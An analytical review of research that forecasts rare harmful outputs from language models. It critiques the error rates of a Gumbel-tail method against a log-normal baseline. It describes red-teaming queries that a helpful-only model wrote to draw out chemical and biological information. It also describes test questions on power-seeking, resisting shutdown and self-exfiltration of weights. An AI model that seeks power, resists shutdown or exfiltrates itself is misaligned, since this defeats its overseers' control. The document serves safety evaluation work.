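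Jones and colleagues suggest that an unbiased method should underestimate the actual maximum half of the time. That standard suits a forecast of the median maximum, which is close to Q(1.44n), but a perfect estimate of Q(n) would be below the actual maximum 63% of the time. The difference in probability between the median maximum and Q(n) is often small. In the example, the median maximum among 100,000 queries is 0.024, and the forecast is 0.021.

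The actual maximum also varies from one deployment to the next. If the line in the example were exactly right, the worst of 100,000 queries would have a probability between 0.012 and 0.068 in 90% of deployments. No forecasting method can remove that variation, because it comes from which queries happen to arrive. A developer who wants a safety margin could replace Q(n) with the upper end of the range, which is close to Q(20n), because a value that only one query in 20n exceeds has about a 5% chance of being exceeded among n queries.

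### Behavior frequency

A developer may want to know how common risky queries are, as well as how risky the worst one is. Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold τ. With τ = 0.5, it is the share of queries that produce the behavior more often than not.

Jones and colleagues forecast the behavior frequency by finding the deployment size n′ at which the forecast quantile equals the threshold, Q(n′) = τ. The frequency is then 1/n′. In practice, a developer can convert τ to a score and read its survival probability directly from the fitted line.

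For τ = 0.1, the score is −0.834, and the line in the example gives ln S = −8.0 × (−0.834) − 22.4, or about −15.7. The frequency is about 1.5 in ten million, so n′ is about 6.6 million. For τ = 0.01, the frequency is about 39 in a million, and for τ = 0.5, it is about one in 100 billion.

These forecasts are sensitive to small errors in the score because the line is steep. Near τ = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the score corresponds to a change in probability from 0.10 to about 0.125. With a slope of −8, that error changes the forecast frequency by a factor of 2.2.

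The shape of the tail matters even more, and misjudging it can distort the forecast of behavior frequency far more than the forecast of worst-query risk. If the scores are normal, as in the previous table, the true fraction of queries with an elicitation probability above 0.1 is about one in a billion, roughly 160 times lower than the line's forecast. At a million queries, the line's forecast of the worst query's elicitation probability is off by only a factor of about two.

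### Aggregate risk

Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of n queries, answered once each, produces the behavior. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that none of the answers shows it is the product of the terms 1 − pᵢ, so

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

This calculation needs the whole distribution of elicitation probabilities, because many slightly risky queries can add up to a large risk. Jones and colleagues simulate a probability for each of the n deployment queries by drawing a random number u between 0 and 1 and taking the elicitation probability at quantile u. When u is below 1 − 1/m, they use the quantile observed in the test of m queries. When u is higher, they use the forecast quantile, because the test is too small to estimate quantiles that high directly. They then put the n simulated probabilities into the formula.

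With m = 1,000, about 999 of every 1,000 simulated queries take a value from the test and one takes a value from the line. If the 990 queries outside the top ten are too safe to matter, the test values for ranks two to ten contribute about two failures per million simulated queries. The values from the line contribute about three per million, even though only one query in 1,000 uses them, because their average probability is about 0.003, three times the highest probability in the test.

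The total is about five expected failures per million queries. Averaged over many simulations, the aggregate risk, meaning the chance of at least one harmful output, is about 5% for 10,000 queries, 40% for 100,000 and 99% for a million. At 100,000 queries, the worst single query has a forecast chance of only 2% of producing a harmful output. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that aggregate risk could be high even when no individual query was likely to produce the harmful output.

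A developer who wants to prevent even one catastrophic answer would look at aggregate risk. Worst-query risk matters more if someone might find an effective query and repeat it. If a query has a 0.021 probability of producing a harmful output, trying it about 33 times gives a 50% chance of at least one such output.

### The log-normal baseline

For comparison, Jones and colleagues use a simpler method that assumes −ln p is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. The elicitation score is the negative of that logarithm, so this is the same as assuming that the scores are normally distributed.

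To fit the baseline, a developer computes the mean and standard deviation of all m scores. The forecast of worst-query risk is the expected maximum of n draws from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, converted back to a probability. For aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues repeatedly draw elicitation probabilities from the fitted distribution. The rescaling keeps these forecasts between 0 and 1 too.

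The baseline forecasts the expected maximum, while the Gumbel-tail method forecasts Q(n). For 100,000 normal draws, the expected maximum is about 4.38 standard deviations above the mean and Q(n) is 4.26, so the baseline's forecasts are a little higher than they would be if it also used Q(n).

Using all the scores makes the baseline less sensitive to a few unusual queries, but it also lets ordinary queries determine the forecast for the extremes. Suppose the 1,000 scores in the example have a mean of −3.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A normal distribution with those values would put fewer than two of the 1,000 scores above the tenth-highest one. It would also put the highest probability in the test at about 0.0002, although the actual highest is 0.001. Because the baseline misses this heavier tail, it would forecast about 0.0026 for 100,000 queries, compared with 0.021 from the line.

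AidanGoth describes the same problem with human height. Heights are close to normal up to two or three standard deviations from the mean, but a normal distribution underestimates how tall the tallest people are. The one-in-1,000 query is already 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, and a forecast for a million queries depends on the distribution's shape at about 4.8 standard deviations.

If the scores were normal, the baseline would be better, since it would fit the right shape to a hundred times as many data points. The Gumbel-tail method would then overestimate risk at large n, as in the earlier table. A developer can partly check whether the scores are normal by comparing the ten highest with the values the fitted normal distribution predicts. Agreement would support the baseline within the range of the test, but would not show whether the scores stay normal beyond it.

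## Accuracy on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information

Most of the experiments by Jones and colleagues concern misuse, in which someone tries to get dangerous information from a model. To test their method, they chose 19 targets, ten chemical and nine biological, and generated a pool of 100,000 queries for each. They could then forecast from a small part of each pool and compare the result with a much larger part.

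Jones and colleagues generated the queries with a "helpful-only" version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had fine-tuned to carry out requests the public version would refuse. They instructed it to write a detailed scenario that would lead another model to the answer without hinting at it. They sampled every query for a target independently, from the same instructions and at temperature 1, so the evaluation and deployment queries came from one distribution, as the method requires. The simulated attackers were also simpler than real ones, because none of them rewrote a query after a refusal.

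The tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The evaluation sets had 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 queries (m), and the deployment sets had from 10,000 to 90,000 (n), in steps of 10,000. The forecasts therefore covered deployments up to 900 times as large as the evaluation set.

Jones and colleagues divided each pool into as many non-overlapping pairs of evaluation and deployment sets as would fit. A pool of 100,000 queries has room for nine pairs when n is 10,000, but only one when n is 50,000 or more. The 19 targets and four models therefore give at most 76 forecasts for each m at those larger deployment sizes. Some pools held fewer than 100,000 queries because Jones and colleagues had removed those that contained the key word.

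### Worst-query risk

The first test was to forecast the highest elicitation probability in the deployment set, measured as the probability that the model would output one fixed harmful sentence. Jones and colleagues scored each forecast by its log error, the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and actual values. A log error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

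The average log error was 1.7 for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.4 for the log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores. These errors correspond to factors of about 50 and about 235. If a forecast of one in a million were off by a factor of 50, the true value would be either one in 20,000 or one in 50 million.

The Gumbel-tail forecasts improved as the evaluation set grew. Each error in the table is the average log error over the nine deployment sizes, converted to a factor.

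| Evaluation queries (m) | Gumbel-tail log error | As a factor | Log-normal log error | As a factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.02 | 105 | 2.41 | 256 |
| 200 | 1.70 | 50 | 2.40 | 250 |
| 500 | 1.63 | 43 | 2.35 | 223 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 22 | 2.33 | 212 |

Using ten times as many queries reduced the Gumbel-tail method's typical error from a factor of 105 to a factor of 22, but barely helped the baseline. A sample of 100 scores already gives a fair estimate of the mean and standard deviation, so most of the baseline's error probably comes from assuming the wrong shape for the tail, which more data doesn't correct.

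The effect of deployment size is less regular. Jones and colleagues write that both methods get worse as the deployment size n grows, the Gumbel-tail method more gradually. With m = 1,000, the baseline's log error does rise, from 2.03 at 10,000 queries to 2.51 at 90,000. The Gumbel-tail error with the same m rises from 1.29 at 10,000 to 1.46 at 70,000, then drops to 1.21 at 90,000. With m = 100, it falls from 2.15 to 1.33 over the whole range, even though the forecast extends the fitted line much further. One possible explanation is that some pools had fewer than 90,000 queries left after the keyword filter, so the average at 90,000 covers fewer targets, and perhaps easier ones.

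The average error of a factor of 50 is also misleading, because most forecasts were much more accurate than that and a minority were much less accurate. The Gumbel-tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value (a log error below 1) 72% of the time. If the average log error of 1.7 covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have an average log error of at least 3.4, which is a factor of about 2,500.

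Many of the largest misses may have had little practical importance, because exact sentences often have tiny probabilities. A forecast of 10⁻¹² for a true value of 10⁻¹⁵ has a log error of 3, but no developer would act differently on the two numbers. Jones and colleagues also measured the absolute difference between forecast and actual probabilities, which averaged less than 0.02 in every setting. But when the actual values are tiny, forecasting zero every time would also give a small absolute error.

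An underestimate could lead a developer to release a model that is more dangerous than it seems. The Gumbel-tail method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. The baseline's underestimates also tended to be larger.

The Gumbel-tail method forecasts the tail quantile Q(n), and even a perfect estimate of Q(n) would be too low in 63% of deployments. The baseline forecasts the expected maximum score, a perfect estimate of which would be too low in about 43% of deployments if the tail has the Gumbel form. By these standards, the Gumbel-tail forecasts were too high and the baseline's were too low. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of the upward bias to the survival values that the Gumbel-tail method assigns to the ten highest scores.

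### Two success rates, 72% and 86%

Jones and colleagues report a higher success rate in their introduction, where they write that 86% of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. Anthropic's plain-language summary repeats the 86% but doesn't mention the 72%. It introduces both sizes with the word "say", as if they were only examples, so a reader could easily take 86% as the method's general success rate. The 72% is the better guide to how the method performed overall, because it covers the full range of evaluation and deployment sizes, including tests of only 100 queries.

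The 86% figure comes from favorable conditions. An evaluation set of 900 is near the top of the range that Jones and colleagues tested, and larger sets gave better forecasts. A deployment of 90,000 also had the lowest average error of the nine deployment sizes for three of the four values of m, and the second lowest for the other. A developer can get the benefit of a larger evaluation set by testing 900 queries rather than 100, but the low error at 90,000 may only reflect which targets had enough queries left.

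The 86% is also based on few forecasts. If Jones and colleagues used non-overlapping sets here too, each combination of target and model allows only one forecast at this size. That gives at most 76 forecasts, of which about 65 would have been within a factor of ten. If all 76 were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 76% to 92%, but the four models answered the same queries, so the forecasts are not fully independent and the real uncertainty is wider.

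### Behavior frequency

To forecast how common risky queries are, Jones and colleagues switched to the key-word measure, the probability that the model produces one revealing word after a prepared opening. They estimated the share of queries that would exceed each of five thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. For each target and each m, they drew 1,000 random evaluation sets. They made forecasts only for cases in which fewer than one query in m exceeded the threshold, where a developer would usually see no such query in the test.

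The table gives the average log errors. For the columns headed "averaged", Jones and colleagues averaged the forecasts from all the evaluation sets in a setting on a log scale, then compared that average with the true frequency.

| Evaluation queries (m) | Gumbel-tail, single | Gumbel-tail, averaged | Log-normal, single | Log-normal, averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 3.31 | 3.07 |
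| 200 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 3.46 | 3.20 |
| 500 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 3.80 | 3.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 4.04 | 3.93 |

A single Gumbel-tail forecast was typically wrong by a factor of six or seven. The log-normal baseline was wrong by a factor of 2,000 with m = 100 and 11,000 with m = 1,000. If one query in 10,000 exceeded the threshold, an 11,000-fold underestimate would put the frequency at about one in 110 million, and the developer would probably ignore the risk. The gap between the methods is much wider for behavior frequency than for worst-query risk because behavior frequency is more sensitive to the shape of the tail.

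Averaging roughly halves the Gumbel-tail log error, which reduces the typical error from a factor of about six to about 2.4. Much of the error in a single forecast therefore comes from which queries were in the evaluation set. The baseline hardly improves, so nearly all its error is systematic. However, a thousand evaluation sets together contain most of the 100,000 queries in the pool, and a developer who had measured that many could count the queries above the threshold directly.

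The Gumbel-tail method's absolute error is less impressive than its comparison with the baseline. If Jones and colleagues took the true frequencies from the pools of 100,000 queries, the frequencies they could observe ranged from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the highest they allowed with m = 1,000. Guessing one in 10,000 every time would then never be wrong by more than a factor of ten. If the true values were spread evenly across that range on a log scale, this guess would have an average log error of 0.5, lower than the Gumbel-tail method's 0.76.

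That guess uses hindsight, because a developer with 1,000 test results doesn't know that the behavior will appear in the next 99,000. But a log error also requires a true frequency above zero, so the comparison leaves out every threshold that no query in the pool exceeded. Those thresholds are where a method that tends to forecast too high would raise false alarms. The experiment gives strong evidence against the log-normal baseline and weaker evidence that the Gumbel-tail method can distinguish a behavior with a frequency of one in 5,000 from one that almost never happens.

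### Aggregate risk

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output in the whole deployment. They returned to the fixed-sentence measure and simulated ten deployments for each setting, with 10,000 to 500,000 queries per deployment. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the average log error was 1.3 for the Gumbel-tail method, a factor of about 19, and 2.5 for the baseline, a factor of about 330.

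The Gumbel-tail error grew slowly, from a factor of 14 at 10,000 queries to 22 at 100,000 and 23 at 500,000. The last figure is weak evidence about larger deployments, because Jones and colleagues drew each deployment with replacement from a pool of only 100,000 queries. A simulated deployment of 500,000 therefore contains each query about five times on average.

In a real deployment of that size, the 400,000 additional queries would be new, and on average about four of them would be riskier than the worst query in a pool of 100,000. Resampling the pool cannot produce such queries, so the simulated "actual" risk is too low. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and call the effect slight. This bias makes underestimates look more accurate than they are and overestimates look less accurate. The test measures how well a forecast combines many small risks at 500,000 queries, but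 it provides no information about the tail beyond one query in 100,000.

### Counting harmful outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku

Jones and colleagues also tested the method on complete answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In this test, a query's elicitation probability is the share of its sampled answers that contain the key word.

The researchers used two sets of instructions for writing queries. The second required each query to include the dangerous question itself, which made it harder to get an answer. As a trial, they generated 100 queries from each set and sampled ten outputs per query. They dropped any case in which a query already reached an elicitation probability of 0.5, since a developer would not need a forecast there. For the remaining cases, they used 10,000 queries with 100 or 500 outputs each.

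The evaluation sets again had 100 to 1,000 queries, but the deployment sets had 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000, so the forecasts were shorter than before. In the easiest setting, both sets had 1,000 queries, which left almost nothing to extrapolate. In the hardest, the deployment set was 100 times as large as the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues don't explain how they kept the sets separate when the deployment set was as large as the whole pool.

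Too many of the probabilities estimated by sampling were zero to fit the log-normal baseline, so Jones and colleagues compared the forecasts with a simpler baseline, which assumes that the highest probability in deployment will equal the highest in the evaluation set.

| Cases | Forecast, absolute error | Forecast, log error | Highest test value, absolute error | Highest test value, log error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
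| All | 0.12 or 0.172 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Highest value below 0.5 in the test and above 0.5 in deployment | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

The forecast was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for the highest test value. The absolute error over all cases is 0.172 in the main text and 0.12 in the appendix. The appendix figure is probably correct, because Jones and colleagues write there that the error "only increases slightly" to 0.16 in the harder cases, which would be a decrease from 0.172. The main-text figure is also suspiciously close to the log error of 0.17 printed beside it.

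The log error of 0.17 in this test is hard to compare with the 1.7 for worst-query risk in the main experiment. The sampling floor limited the non-zero values here to about two orders of magnitude, or nearly three with 500 outputs, whereas fixed-sentence probabilities span many more. The forecasts also extended the fitted line less far than in the main experiment. A fairer comparison is with using the highest test value as the forecast, and the method's log error was almost two-thirds lower than that.

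A developer would most want to catch the harder cases, in which usually no query in the test works but one in deployment does. The highest test value had an absolute error of 0.57 and was off by a factor of 5.4, which would fit, for example, a rise from 0.13 in the test to 0.70 in deployment. In 75% of these cases, the forecast was above 0.5 and would have warned the developer.

This success rate doesn't measure false alarms. Suppose a developer has 100 cases with no test value above 0.5, and 20 of them will exceed 0.5 in deployment. The forecast would flag 15 of those 20. If it also flagged one in 20 of the other 80, it would raise four false alarms, and 79% of its warnings would be correct. If it flagged one in five, it would raise 16 false alarms, and more than half of its warnings would be wrong. Because the method tended to forecast too high in the main experiment, a developer would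 need to know the false alarm rate before deciding how seriously to take a warning.

The low log error in the harder cases also results partly from how Jones and colleagues selected them. When the true value is above 0.5, an overestimate can't be wrong by more than a factor of two, because no probability exceeds 1. An upward bias therefore adds little to the log error in these cases.

Sampling noise affects both the forecast and the maximum it is compared with. The "actual" maximum is the highest share of harmful outputs that any query produced in 100 or 500 samples, and the query with that share often ranks first partly by chance. The evaluation scores behind the forecast contain the same kind of noise, so the experiment tests whether the method can forecast the highest measured share, which tends to be above the highest true probability.

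For behavior frequency, the average log error was 0.76 for single forecasts and 0.52 after averaging. The single-forecast error matches that of the key-word measure, but the error after averaging is somewhat higher. When Jones and colleagues plotted all the measured probabilities, many but not all of the tails were roughly straight. The straight-line pattern therefore does not seem to be limited to exact sentences, which is probably the most important result of this experiment. The experiment covered only one small model and deployments of at most 10,000 queries.

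### Choosing a model to write the test queries

Jones and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts lead to better decisions, using the example of red-teaming, in which a developer attacks its own model to find failures before others do. The red-teamer has a fixed budget and wants to find the query with the highest probability of producing the harmful sentence. They can use a cheap model to write many queries or an expensive model to write fewer queries that are likely to be better.

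Claude 3.5 Haiku is the cheap model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the expensive one. The red-teamer first gets m queries from each model, with m between 100 and 1,000, and fits a line to each set. The budget then pays for either n queries from Haiku or n/c from Sonnet, where c is the assumed ratio of Sonnet's price to Haiku's (10, 20, 50 or 100). With n = 50,000 and c = 10, the red-teamer has to forecast whether the most effective of 50,000 Haiku queries will be more effective than the best of 5,000 Sonnet queries. Only the order of the two maxima matters, so an error that affects both equally doesn't change the choice of model.

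Over 223 settings, the forecast picked the better model 63% of the time. A red-teamer who always picked the model that was better more often would have been right 54% of the time, or about 20 fewer correct choices. The sizes and price ratios allow only 144 combinations, so the settings must also differ in something else, perhaps the target. Many settings presumably reuse the same queries, which makes the results less informative than 223 independent trials.

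In many settings the two options led to similar maxima, so a wrong choice made little difference. Where the true maxima differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time, the only result of this test that Anthropic's summary includes. This figure measures practical value better than the 63% does, because it counts only the choices that matter. But Jones and colleagues don't report how often always picking the same model would have been right in those settings. If one model was better in 70% of them, a forecast that is right 79% of the time would add little.

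The method's bias may also favor Haiku, the cheaper model. Jones and colleagues found that the forecasts tended to be slightly too high here, and that the overestimate grew with the length of the forecast. With the same m for both models, the Haiku line has to extend c times as far as the Sonnet line, so this bias would make Haiku look better than it is.

The assumed price ratios were much higher than the actual one. Willison's post about the model's release, *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, lists $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and $3 and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a ratio of 3. Anthropic's product page, also titled *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, lists lower Haiku prices of $0.80 and $4, which would raise the ratio only to 3.75. At a ratio of 3, the budget for 50,000 Haiku queries would buy about 16,700 Sonnet queries instead of 5,000, and the better choice could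 easily change.

Some other models did differ in price by amounts in the assumed range. In Willison's list, Claude 3 Opus costs 60 times as much as Claude 3 Haiku. Cheap models have also become cheaper since then. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists prices of $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, a tenth of the launch price of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The test is therefore a reasonable model of the general problem, but not of the choice between the two models that Jones and colleagues used.

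### What this accuracy is worth to a developer

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, gives some idea of what developers consider an accurate forecast. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. These rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, a difference of a factor of 21.

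Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on their method. With its largest evaluation set, the Gumbel-tail method had a typical error of about the same size for worst-query risk, a factor of 22. But the two methods have different purposes. Williams and colleagues count failures that have already appeared in the simulation, and they point out that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear among a million. Counting would then give an estimate of zero, and a forecast wrong by a factor of 20 could still be more useful.

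Williams and colleagues also showed why a forecast should be compared with a simple alternative. They compared their simulation with the assumption that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. The simulation was better in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. Jones and colleagues made such a comparison only in the Haiku experiment, where the alternative was to use the highest test value as the forecast. In the main misuse experiments, they compared their method only with the log-normal baseline, which did badly.

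The usefulness of a forecast depends on how close it is to the probability at which a developer would act. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if any of 90,000 queries has more than a 1% chance of producing a harmful sentence. If the forecast is 10⁻⁹, the true value could be 2,500 times higher and still be far below 1%. If the forecast is 10⁻³, the true value would only have to be ten times higher to reach 1%, and more than a quarter of the forecasts in the main experiment were off by more than a factor of ten. In the second case, it makes sense to test more queries.

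The developer could also multiply each forecast by ten as a safety margin. In the main experiment, 28% of forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of ten, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. If forecasts with large errors were too low as often as forecasts overall, about 10% of all forecasts would still understate the risk after the adjustment. Jones and colleagues don't give an uncertainty range for each forecast, though they suggest adding one in later work, so a developer has only these overall error rates to use.

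A forecast can overestimate the probability of one particular sentence and still underestimate the probability of a harmful answer in any wording. If the sentence accounted for a thousandth of all harmful answers to a query, a forecast 50 times too high for the sentence would be 20 times too low for all harmful answers. The upward bias is therefore not a dependable safety margin, except perhaps in the Haiku experiment, which counted answers in many wordings.

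The results also depend on how the queries were written. Pernice and Aranguri remark in *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* that the pattern found by Jones and colleagues may reflect variety in the dataset's prompts more than variety in the model's outputs. Angell and colleagues had a model rewrite each harmful request in 25 ways. For one request, the probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4, an open model, was about 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the most harmful rewording. A query generator that produced more varied wordings could therefore give a very different tail for the same target and model.

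The direction of the errors also depends on the type of query. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models on real user prompts marked as toxic and found that the forecasts were too low for all of them. To use the accuracy figures from the misuse experiments, a developer would need queries similar to the ones in those experiments. Otherwise, it would need to check the forecasts on a large sample of its own queries.

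This check is practical when one forward pass measures each query, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated deployments were small enough to serve as evaluation sets. The method is needed only for deployments too large to measure. The longest worst-query forecast they checked was for a deployment 900 times the size of the test, whereas going from a test of 100,000 queries to a billion is a factor of 10,000. They expect forecasts for billions of queries to take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but the developer of a large public chatbot would have no measured error rate for a forecast at that scale.

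## Accuracy on power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration choices

The misuse experiments assume that someone is trying to get a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues at Anthropic also tested their forecasts on misaligned choices that a model might make without anyone seeking them. In these tests, the query is a developer's system prompt, and the target behavior is choosing the misaligned option in a two-option question. A high worst-query risk means that at least one of n ordinary applications probably has instructions that make the model likely to choose the misaligned option, and the model would do so for all of that application's users.

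Jones and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) to write the system prompts. They combined 21 fields of work with 15 tones, three levels of detail and three levels of reliance on examples. The model wrote 35 prompts for each of the 2,835 combinations, or about 100,000 in total. None of the instructions for writing these prompts asked for misaligned behavior.

The model that wrote the questions was also the only one tested on them. There were 41 questions on power-seeking, 33 on self-preservation and 33 on self-exfiltration, in which a model moves its weights (the numbers that define it) or important information to an outside location. In one power-seeking question, a government agency wants help with its decisions, and the assistant can either analyze data for existing policies or create new ones. Creating new policies counts as misaligned because it would let the assistant shape how the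 agency governs. In one self-preservation question, the model must choose whether to resist or accept a temporary shutdown for an update.

### Worst-query risk

For each question, Jones and colleagues used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 system prompts to forecast the highest probability of the misaligned letter among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average absolute error over all questions was 0.05 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.12 for the log-normal baseline. The log errors were 0.06 and 0.12, or factors of 1.14 and 1.32. Anthropic's summary of the work highlights the absolute errors and describes the method's error as 2.5 times lower.

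That comparison makes the method look better than it is because it includes many questions for which no developer would need a forecast. If a system prompt in the evaluation set already gives the misaligned option a probability of 0.95, the developer knows about the problem, and the highest probability in a much larger deployment will almost certainly be between 0.95 and 1. Any method that starts from the highest observed values will then have a small error.

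Errors in the slope matter less when the highest probabilities are already close to 1. Suppose the tenth-highest of 1,000 probabilities is 0.80 and the highest is 0.95. A line through those two points forecasts 0.997 for 100,000 prompts, and a line from the highest point with half the slope forecasts 0.988, a difference of less than 0.01. If the two probabilities are 0.10 and 0.30 instead, lines drawn the same way forecast 0.72 and 0.53. The log-normal baseline can be wrong even when the highest probabilities are close to 1, because it fits all the scores and doesn't have to pass near the highest ones.

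Jones and colleagues also report errors for harder questions, on which no prompt in the evaluation set had reached 0.5. The absolute error was 0.14 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.18 for the baseline, and the log errors were 0.19 and 0.28, respectively. The Gumbel-tail method is still more accurate, but its advantage in absolute error shrinks from a factor of 2.5 to about 1.3.

The Gumbel-tail log error was 0.057 overall and 0.19 on the harder questions. If both averages weight every forecast equally, the harder questions made up at most about 30% of the forecasts, and that would require no error on the easy ones. At that share, the harder questions would contribute about a sixth of the gap between the two methods' absolute errors. The rest would come from the easy questions, on which the evaluation set had already exposed the problem.

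A fairer baseline would use the highest probability in the evaluation set as its forecast. Jones and colleagues used this baseline in their sampling experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku but don't report it here. The baseline would probably have done very well on the easy questions.

The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low in 24% of cases, compared with 34% for misuse, so the method leans even further toward overestimates here. With 100 or 200 evaluation prompts, the baseline's forecasts were too low in more than 90% of cases. As with misuse, Jones and colleagues don't report how often the method raised false alarms. The percentages for the larger deployments are consistent with a total of 109 forecasts, about one per question (the three question sets add up to 107), so each has a margin of error of roughly eight points.

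### Averages over ten questions

The answer to a single question may depend more on the question's wording than on a general tendency to seek power. Jones and colleagues therefore drew ten random subsets of ten questions for each type of behavior and gave every system prompt a combined score on each subset. They calculated this score in three ways, as the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum of the probabilities of the misaligned option. The minimum is high only if the prompt makes the misaligned option likely on all ten questions.

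On these combined scores, the baseline had lower absolute error (0.06 against 0.07) and the Gumbel-tail method had lower log error (0.10 against 0.14). Absolute error depends mostly on the larger probabilities and log error gives more weight to the small ones, so neither method is clearly better. The table shows absolute errors averaged over the nine deployment sizes.

| Evaluation prompts (m) | Single questions, Gumbel-tail | Single questions, log-normal | Ten-question scores, Gumbel-tail | Ten-question scores, log-normal |
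| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.065 | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.057 |
| 200 | 0.051 | 0.128 | 0.076 | 0.056 |
| 500 | 0.045 | 0.124 | 0.065 | 0.055 |
| 1,000 | 0.036 | 0.122 | 0.055 | 0.056 |

The baseline's lead on the combined scores comes entirely from the smaller evaluation sets. With 1,000 prompts, the two methods are almost equally accurate. The baseline may do so much better here than on single questions because it assumes normal scores, and averages tend to be closer to normally distributed than the values that go into them. The baseline still forecasts too low in 80% of cases, compared with 22% for the Gumbel-tail method.

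A developer who wants to know whether an application will make the model generally inclined to seek power would care more about the combined scores than about any one question. For the combined scores, the Gumbel-tail method's main advantage is that its errors tend to overestimate the risk rather than underestimate it.

### Behavior frequency

The other forecast was the share of system prompts that give the misaligned option a probability above 0.5, meaning the model would choose it at temperature 0. Jones and colleagues used only evaluation sets in which no prompt had reached 0.5, so easy cases don't inflate these results.

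The Gumbel-tail method had an average log error of 1.05, a factor of about 11, while the baseline had an average log error of 4.10, a factor of about 12,500. If one prompt in 20,000 makes the model choose the misaligned option, a typical Gumbel-tail forecast would be either one in 1,800 or one in 220,000. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were somewhat less accurate here than for misuse, and increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 prompts only reduced the log error from 1.05 to 1.03.

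Averaging the forecasts from many evaluation sets reduced the Gumbel-tail log error to 0.54, equivalent to an error of a factor of about 3.4. Jones and colleagues write that averaging left the baseline unchanged, but their table shows its log error rising from 4.10 to 5.39, the latter equivalent to a factor of nearly 250,000. Averaging can't cause this rise on any one question, because the error of the averaged forecast is never larger than the average error of the individual forecasts. Either the questions are weighted differently in the two figures or the table contains a mistake. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main result, since the baseline is too inaccurate to be useful at either value.

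### What a choice between two letters shows

All these errors compare forecast probabilities of answer letters with observed ones, so the forecasts could be accurate even if the questions measured nothing important. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their sets of synthetic questions were fairly small, and that a model's multiple-choice answers might not reflect its behavior on more open-ended prompts.

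Some of the options are also debatable examples of misalignment, although resisting a shutdown is a much clearer case. In the government question, the user offers the assistant both tasks, and many people would accept either choice. A system prompt that describes a bold policy adviser could raise the probability that the model chooses to create new policies without making it more inclined to seize power.

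*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a check on a different set of multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time with a benign system prompt and 99% of the time with one describing a misaligned AI. Models fine-tuned on narrow examples of harmful behavior, which can make a model misaligned more generally, also chose the misaligned option much more often. Multiple-choice questions can therefore detect severe misalignment when the bad option is obvious. The check is less informative about mild cases, because a model that plays a misaligned AI when prompted has shown only that it can recognize the misaligned option.

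The format allows only two answers, whereas *Mind the Gap* (2026) also lets models answer that two actions are equally good or that the choice depends on the circumstances. The order of the options is another problem. The misaligned option is A in both example questions that Jones and colleagues print, and they don't describe swapping the letters. A general preference for A could push a system prompt's elicitation probability above 0.5 without any change in the model's inclinations, though it would have little effect on the accuracy of the forecasts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark with a similar two-letter mode, randomizes the letters.

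Even when a question is well designed, the model only answers about an action and does not take it. There is reasonable evidence that a model's choices predict its other choices and its advice. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five models which of two entities they preferred, for every pair from a list of 72. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the models' later advice on where a user should donate. But the researchers found no evidence that the preferences affected performance on complex agentic tasks, in which the models used tools and took several steps.

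*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct support for two-option questions. The study gave models 3,000 detailed dilemmas, including some about power-seeking and self-preservation, and inferred from their choices how each model ranked 16 values. Across 28 models, the ratings of six of those values correlated moderately, with strengths between 0.40 and 0.55, with scores on HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests. However, complying with a harmful request is different from seeking power.

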